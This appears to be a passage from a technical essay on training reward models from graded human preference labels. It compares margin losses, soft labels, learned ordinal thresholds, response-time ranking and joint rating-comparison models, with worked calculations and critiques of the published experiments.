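In the Llama 2 tests, margins made the reward model more accurate on pairs that annotators found clearly different. Margins also pushed scores towards two extremes, and larger margins strengthened both effects. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that using a margin on all the data improved the reward model. On pairs with a strong preference, a margin alone helped little, but combining it with soft labels worked particularly well. Llama 3's developers dropped the margin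 because its benefit shrank as they scaled up, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The same book describes how to calculate margins from ratings of single answers. If one answer is rated 5 and the other 2, the margin is 3. This mistakenly assumes that the ratings are evenly spaced, which threshold models do not require.

### What the margin loss leaves out

If a loss comes from a probability model, e^(−loss) is the probability of the annotator's answer, and the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. The margin loss fails this test. For two answers with equal rewards, margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give 0.047, 0.119, 0.269 and 0.500 for the four labels that favour B. The four that favour A give the same numbers, so the total is about 1.87. (The weighted loss, with three labels in each direction, gives 1.75.)

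This total depends on the rewards. It is 3.14 at a gap of 3 and approaches 4 as the gap grows. A constant total other than 1 would be harmless, because dividing by it wouldn't change which rewards fit best.

In the threshold model, g(d − m) is the probability that the perceived gap exceeds m, so under the margin loss "slightly better" means "at least slightly better". The labels then describe overlapping events, so their probabilities add up to more than 1. Because the margin loss has no upper threshold, it is only 0.007 when the network gives a gap of 6 to a pair labelled "slightly better". A threshold model in which this label covers gaps from 1 to 2 gives a loss of 4.5 for the same pair.

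Dividing by the total would turn the margin loss into a proper model and add the logarithm of the total to the loss. This logarithm rises from 0.63 for equal rewards to 1.39 for very large gaps. The margin loss omits it and so favours large gaps, which may partly explain the extreme scores in the Llama 2 tests.

### Soft labels with an assumption behind them

To justify soft labels, Liu and colleagues assign each label a value Z between 0 and 1, for example 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on a five-level scale. They assume that, for any pair of answers, the average of Z over the annotators who might judge it equals the share of the population that prefers answer B. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after a competition in which 787 guesses at an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight.

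Suppose 80% of people prefer response B to response A. With two labels, 80% of annotators have to answer 1 (B is better) and the rest 0 (A is better). If annotators can also answer 0.5 for a tie, 60% could answer 1 and 40% 0.5. The average label is 0.8 in both cases, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06.

The soft-label loss is linear in Z, so its expected value depends only on that average. With unlimited data, both scales would lead to the same reward model. The main theorem concerns limited data and uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random noise. If each answer on one feedback scale equals the expected answer on a coarser scale, the finer scale's complexity is no larger. Any scale that satisfies the assumption is at least as good as a binary one by this measure.

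A five-level scale isn't necessarily better than a three-level one, because annotators who used only its two ends would be giving binary feedback. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee on test error, but it doesn't show how much the error will fall.

The assumption is demanding because it depends on the numbers assigned to the verbal labels. In the earlier example of graded comparisons, with a gap of 0.4, a noise scale of 0.5 and thresholds at 0.3 and 1, the five labels have an average value of 0.63, whereas B would be preferred in 69% of plain comparisons. Training on these soft labels would therefore estimate the gap at 0.27 instead of 0.4. Larger gaps shrink by a roughly similar proportion, so the ranking of answers stays the same and the error is mostly a change of scale.

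Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer this answer, so that the label matches its numerical value. Annotators then have to forecast other people's opinions rather than report their own preference.

In the experiments, finer scales led to more accurate reward models, both on data like the training data and on other data. Replacing some of the training pairs with ties also helped, up to a point. One of the four kinds of feedback was the exact population probability, which no annotator could supply, so the answers presumably came from a simulation that satisfied the assumption. The results support the theorem but don't test whether people's answers satisfy the assumption.

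### Learning the thresholds by gradient descent

Afsharrad and colleagues learned the thresholds together with the rewards instead of using the hand-picked numbers. Their data use seven labels, from "significantly worse" through "about equal" to "significantly better", so six thresholds divide the range of possible gaps. In this ordered-logit model, the probability of a label is the usual difference between two values of the logistic function, with d in place of f, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

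If the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5 and the gap is 1 in favour of B, the seven labels, from "B is significantly worse" to "B is significantly better", have probabilities of 0.029, 0.047, 0.107, 0.195, 0.245, 0.195 and 0.182.

If the annotator chooses "better", the label for gaps from 1.5 to 2.5, the slope of the loss is −0.44 with respect to the gap, 1.20 with respect to the lower threshold and −0.76 with respect to the upper one. A gradient step therefore raises the gap, lowers the threshold at 1.5 and raises the one at 2.5. Each label widens its own interval and moves the gap towards it. Pairs with neighbouring labels move the same thresholds the other way, and the thresholds settle where these effects balance.

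As in Chu and Ghahramani's work, the program adjusts the logarithms of the distances between thresholds, which keeps the thresholds in order. The learning rate for the thresholds is 1,000 times the rate for the network.

The paper's second loss, the all-threshold loss, treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the gap is above it. Each label determines the answers to all six questions, and the loss is the sum of six logistic losses. A prediction that misses by three levels is on the wrong side of more thresholds than one that misses by one, so its loss is higher. Since one judgement counts as six, this isn't a probability model either. In the example, e^(−loss) sums to 0.58 over the seven labels rather than 1. The researchers present the loss as a direct penalty on errors and don't claim it is a distribution.

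The printed formula for this loss mistakenly places the gap one interval too low for labels that favour B. "Slightly better" gets the same interval as "about equal", and no label covers the range above the highest threshold. If the software followed the formula, the error would have put the method at a disadvantage in the tests.

### Symmetry and the claim to be first

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if swapping the answers only reverses the label, the thresholds must be symmetric around zero, so only three of the six need to be learned. They also test a version that learns all six separately, arguing that people may be more cautious about strong praise than strong criticism.

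That argument doesn't fit comparisons well. An annotator who says that B is significantly better than A is also saying that A is significantly worse than B, so the same judgement is both praise and criticism. Asymmetric thresholds could represent a habit of favouring the answer shown first, but if the order in the data is random, there is no asymmetry to model.

The paper describes itself as the first principled framework for such labels in reward modelling. Its statistical model, including the symmetry, goes back to Rao and Kupper in 1967 and Agresti in 1992. The paper cites McCullagh's work on ordinal regression but neither of these. Liu and colleagues had also published a probability model for graded comparisons of language-model answers in 2024, which the paper lists among the heuristics. The paper's new contribution is to fit the old model to large neural networks and test it against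 the losses that developers use.

### Why the scale can grow without limit

With the noise scale fixed at 1, multiplying the rewards and thresholds by a number c has the same effect as dividing the noise by c. If every gap in the training data lies in the correct interval, less noise always makes the labels more probable.

A reward gap of 2, in the middle of the interval for "better", gives a loss of 1.41. Multiplying the gap and the thresholds by a factor c reduces the loss to 0.77 when c is 2 and to 0.01 when c is 10. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that when every pair lies in the correct interval, the total loss approaches zero as c grows, so no finite solution minimizes it. A single pair in the wrong interval prevents this, because its loss grows in proportion to c.

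In a run without any penalty, thresholds and rewards kept growing throughout training. This is consistent with the theorem but doesn't quite confirm it, because the theorem's condition may not have held. Even with a penalty, a model trained on the same data put only about 85% of the training pairs in the correct interval.

As a remedy, the researchers add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss, which they say guarantees a finite solution and fixes the scale of the rewards. This is true for the five inner labels, because if the thresholds can't grow, a gap that moves far outside the label's interval makes the loss large.

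Penalising the thresholds does not stop the reward gap d from growing without limit for pairs with the two outermost labels. The loss for "significantly better" is −ln g(d − b), where b is the highest threshold. This is the margin loss with b as a learned margin, and for any fixed b it keeps falling as d grows. If the data contain only one pair, labelled "significantly better", the thresholds can shrink towards zero while d grows, and the penalised loss approaches zero without reaching it.

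Other comparisons can supply the missing limit. If A, B and C all answer the same prompt, and the gaps from A to B and from B to C both have inner labels, then the gap from A to C is also bounded, because it is the sum of two bounded gaps. With only two answers per prompt, any limit has to come from the network, which may be unable to raise one gap without changing others.

In practice the growth is probably too slow to matter. Once d is well above b, the gradient on the gap shrinks exponentially as the gap grows. With a constant learning rate and a gap that can move freely, going from 5 to 10 units above the threshold takes almost 150 times as many steps as reaching 5. In the experiments, average rewards leveled off with the penalty, helped by a learning rate that fell during training. Adding a small penalty on the rewards themselves would prevent unlimited growth.

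The penalty also brings back some of the tuning the method was meant to remove. The researchers chose λ between 0.1 and 5, varying it by model and data set.

### How well the learned thresholds worked

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two data sets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested the models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two benchmarks that measure how often a reward model gives the better answer the higher score. This gave 12 combinations of model, data set and benchmark.

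| Loss | Mean accuracy over the 12 combinations | Times best |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 71.1% | 7 |
| Weights | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margins | 69.1% | 1 |
| All-threshold | 68.0% | 1 |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft labels | 66.8% | 1 |

The symmetric model has the best average, but learning the thresholds can't be the whole reason, because the other two methods that learn thresholds did worse than fixed margins and fixed weights. The asymmetric version adds only three parameters to a network with billions, yet it scored 3.5 points lower than the symmetric one. Either the extra freedom did a lot of harm or results vary considerably from run to run. Every experiment used a single random seed, so we can't tell which from the tables.

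These tables omit the plain Bradley–Terry loss, which most developers use. It appears in one separate comparison, on RewardBench with a Llama model and HelpSteer2, where it made 433 errors and the symmetric model made 282. The average gap on wrongly ranked pairs was 3.83 for plain Bradley–Terry and 0.50 for the symmetric model.

The researchers describe this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. Part of the reduction is only a change of scale, because their penalty keeps the rewards small and plain Bradley–Terry had no penalty. Dividing plain Bradley–Terry's rewards by 7.6 would give the same average severity without changing any ranking. The difference does matter if the reward gaps are read as probabilities. When the plain model was wrong, its average gap corresponded to about 98% confidence, compared with about 62% for the symmetric model. But rescaling after training is a simple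 way to correct overconfidence, and the comparison doesn't include it.

### Predicting the strength of a preference

A threshold model can also predict which label an annotator will choose. Afsharrad and colleagues say in their introduction that about 85% of predictions on held-out data were within one level of the annotator's label. That figure is for the HelpSteer3 validation data, where about 55% were exactly right. On the 448 test pairs of HelpSteer2, the symmetric model got 29.7% exactly right and 72.5% within one level. It got 60.2% and 95.7% on the training pairs, so it had partly memorised them.

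If people used all seven labels equally often, always predicting "about equal" would be within one level 43% of the time. That figure would be higher if people preferred the milder labels. The paper doesn't report this baseline, which makes the 72.5% hard to judge.

Training an ordinary reward model first and fitting the thresholds afterwards did much worse on the test pairs.

| Method | Exactly right | Within one level | Within two levels |
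|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds learned with the rewards | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |
| Margins, thresholds added later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Soft labels, thresholds added later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Weights, thresholds added later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |

The researchers conclude that joint training is essential, but the last row suggests a problem with the test. Always predicting "about equal" is within two levels of every label except the two extremes, so it would beat 44.0% unless more than half the labels were extreme. Six well-placed thresholds should do at least as well as that. The likely cause is that the researchers fitted the added thresholds to the same pairs that had trained the rewards. A network usually gives larger reward gaps to pairs it has memorised, which puts the thresholds too far out for new pairs. Fitting them on separate pairs would be a fairer test.

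### Shifted and random labels

To test robustness, Afsharrad and colleagues altered a share of the training labels. They moved each affected label up or down one level at random in one series, and replaced it with a random choice from all seven labels in the other. The table gives the symmetric model's average accuracy.

| Share of labels altered | Shifted, RewardBench | Shifted, RM-Bench | Random, RewardBench | Random, RM-Bench |
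|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 66.9% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 65.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 64.7% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Shifting every label by one level did almost no harm, but such a shift can turn "slightly better" only into "about equal" or "better", so it never reverses a preference. Both benchmarks measure only which answer scores higher, and the shifts mostly preserve that information.

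The researchers call the shifts systematic and say that the thresholds absorb them, but shifts that go up or down with equal probability are random noise. An annotator who always overstates the strength of a preference would be making a systematic error, and learned thresholds could absorb it. Always favouring the first answer would also be a systematic error, but symmetric thresholds could not absorb it.

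Replacing labels with random ones is a harder test. Three in seven of these replacements reverse a preference, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of the preferences. At this level, accuracy fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench but did not fall on RM-Bench.

The first column also gives a rough idea of the variation between runs. Accuracy ranges from 80.8% to 84.6% with no steady trend, and it is highest on the data with every label altered. This range is wider than the symmetric model's lead of about two points over margins and weights. That lead is an average over 12 results, so it is steadier than any one of them, but repeating the runs with other seeds would give stronger evidence.

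### Strength without labels

Graded labels take extra effort, and people use the words differently. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) instead infers the strength of a preference from how people answer, using signals such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Reading speed can also affect response time, so it compares times only within a group, such as the answers of one annotator.

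Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an artificial item with a gap of zero at the end. It then fits the Plackett–Luce model, which fills the ranking one place at a time. The probability that a comparison is placed next is e^d, where d is its gap, divided by the sum of e^d over all items not yet placed.

Suppose an annotator makes two comparisons, and the reward model scores the preferred answers 1.5 and 0.5 above the rejected ones. If the comparison with the larger gap was faster, the ranking has probability 0.63 · 0.62 = 0.39. If it was slower, the probability is 0.23 · 0.82 = 0.19. Training therefore widens the gaps for fast comparisons relative to slow ones. Ranking the zero item last favors positive gaps, and when a group has one comparison, the loss equals the Bradley–Terry loss.

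The method has no thresholds, so annotators don't have to mean the same thing by "slightly" or "significantly". It could also use graded labels, by ranking each annotator's comparisons by label. Without thresholds, though, the model can't predict a label. It also uses the same noise scale for choosing between answers and for ranking by response time, although response time could be a much noisier signal.

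In tests with simulated choices and response times, Kaufmann and colleagues matched Bradley–Terry's results with 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, so the gain came from the times, not the form of the loss. They also report gains on language data, using agreement between annotators to measure preference strength.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

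Graded comparisons don't determine the level of the rewards, and they leave more undetermined for language models than for gaits, because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. Adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt wouldn't change any comparison probability. Even unlimited comparisons therefore wouldn't show whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the worst answer to another, though ratings of single answers could.

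The weighted loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference* contains only the comparison and its strength, so it is not a joint likelihood of ratings and comparisons, despite the paper's subtitle, "Complementing Ratings with Preferences". *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) comes closer. A language model reads an answer and gives a probability to each score from 1 to 9, based on its predictions for the next digit. The probability that B beats A is the chance that a score drawn for B is higher than one drawn independently for A.

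The researchers then add quality labels. "Bad" covers scores 1 to 3, "normal" 4 to 6 and "good" 7 to 9. When both answers in a pair are labelled, they add up the probabilities of all score combinations in which each score fits its label and the preferred answer has the higher score. They write this sum as a probability conditional on the labels, but they don't divide by the probability of the labels, so it is the joint probability of the two labels and the comparison. It therefore serves as a single likelihood for both kinds of feedback.

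This model uses one noisy score per answer to produce both labels and comparisons, as when a person reuses one impression of a behaviour. The likelihood of Li and colleagues instead draws a new error for each label and each comparison.

Because the answer with the higher label is always preferred under this model, the comparison adds nothing when the labels differ. Suppose the model gives B a 60% chance of being "good" and A a 50% chance of being "normal". The probability of both labels is 0.30, and it is still 0.30 once we include the preference for B, since "good" always beats "normal". A preference for the answer with the lower label is impossible under the model. The researchers removed such pairs, which they say made up less than 0.1% of the data. Most of the labels came from the language model GPT-4o. Human labels and preferences may be less consistent with each other, as Bansal and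 colleagues found.

When two answers have different labels, the original method stops pushing their scores further apart once both lie in the right ranges. The researchers therefore widened the set of accepted score combinations into a triangle, a step they call region flooding. Removing this step lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.9 points on a benchmark of answers with checkable solutions. But the widened set includes scores outside the labelled ranges, so the loss is no longer the probability of the labels. Among the language-model methods discussed here, only the original version, which the researchers abandoned, fits ratings and comparisons in one likelihood.

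The labels had mixed effects on ranking. Across four model sizes, adding them changed the average over four benchmarks by −0.3 to +0.7 points. At every size, accuracy rose on the two benchmarks from one collection and fell on RewardBench. The researchers blame errors in GPT-4o's labels.

A smaller test on role-playing dialogues supports this explanation, because six human experts labeled the dialogues. Its score combined accuracy on pairs with success at picking good and bad answers from a set.

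| Training method | Role-play data only | With general comparisons added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley–Terry with weights from the labels | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Score distribution, no labels | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Score distribution with labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The labels helped in both columns, including the one where half the training pairs had no labels. Part of the score depends on whether the top answer is "good" and the bottom one "bad", which is close to what the model learns from the labels.

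The labels had a clearer effect on the level of the scores. Experts chose 100 good and 100 poor answers. Without labels, the 32-billion-parameter model generally scored the good answers above 5 and the poor ones below. With labels, it scored the good ones closer to 7 to 9 and the poor ones closer to 1 to 3, ranges whose boundaries it could not have learned from comparisons.

With five rating steps and seven levels of comparison, a version with thresholds would need only eight extra parameters: four thresholds for the ratings, three for the comparisons and one noise scale for the ratings. Gradient descent could learn them along with the rewards. Unlike the score distribution, this version would allow a rating and a comparison to disagree, and the fitted noise scale would measure how much less reliable the ratings were than the comparisons.
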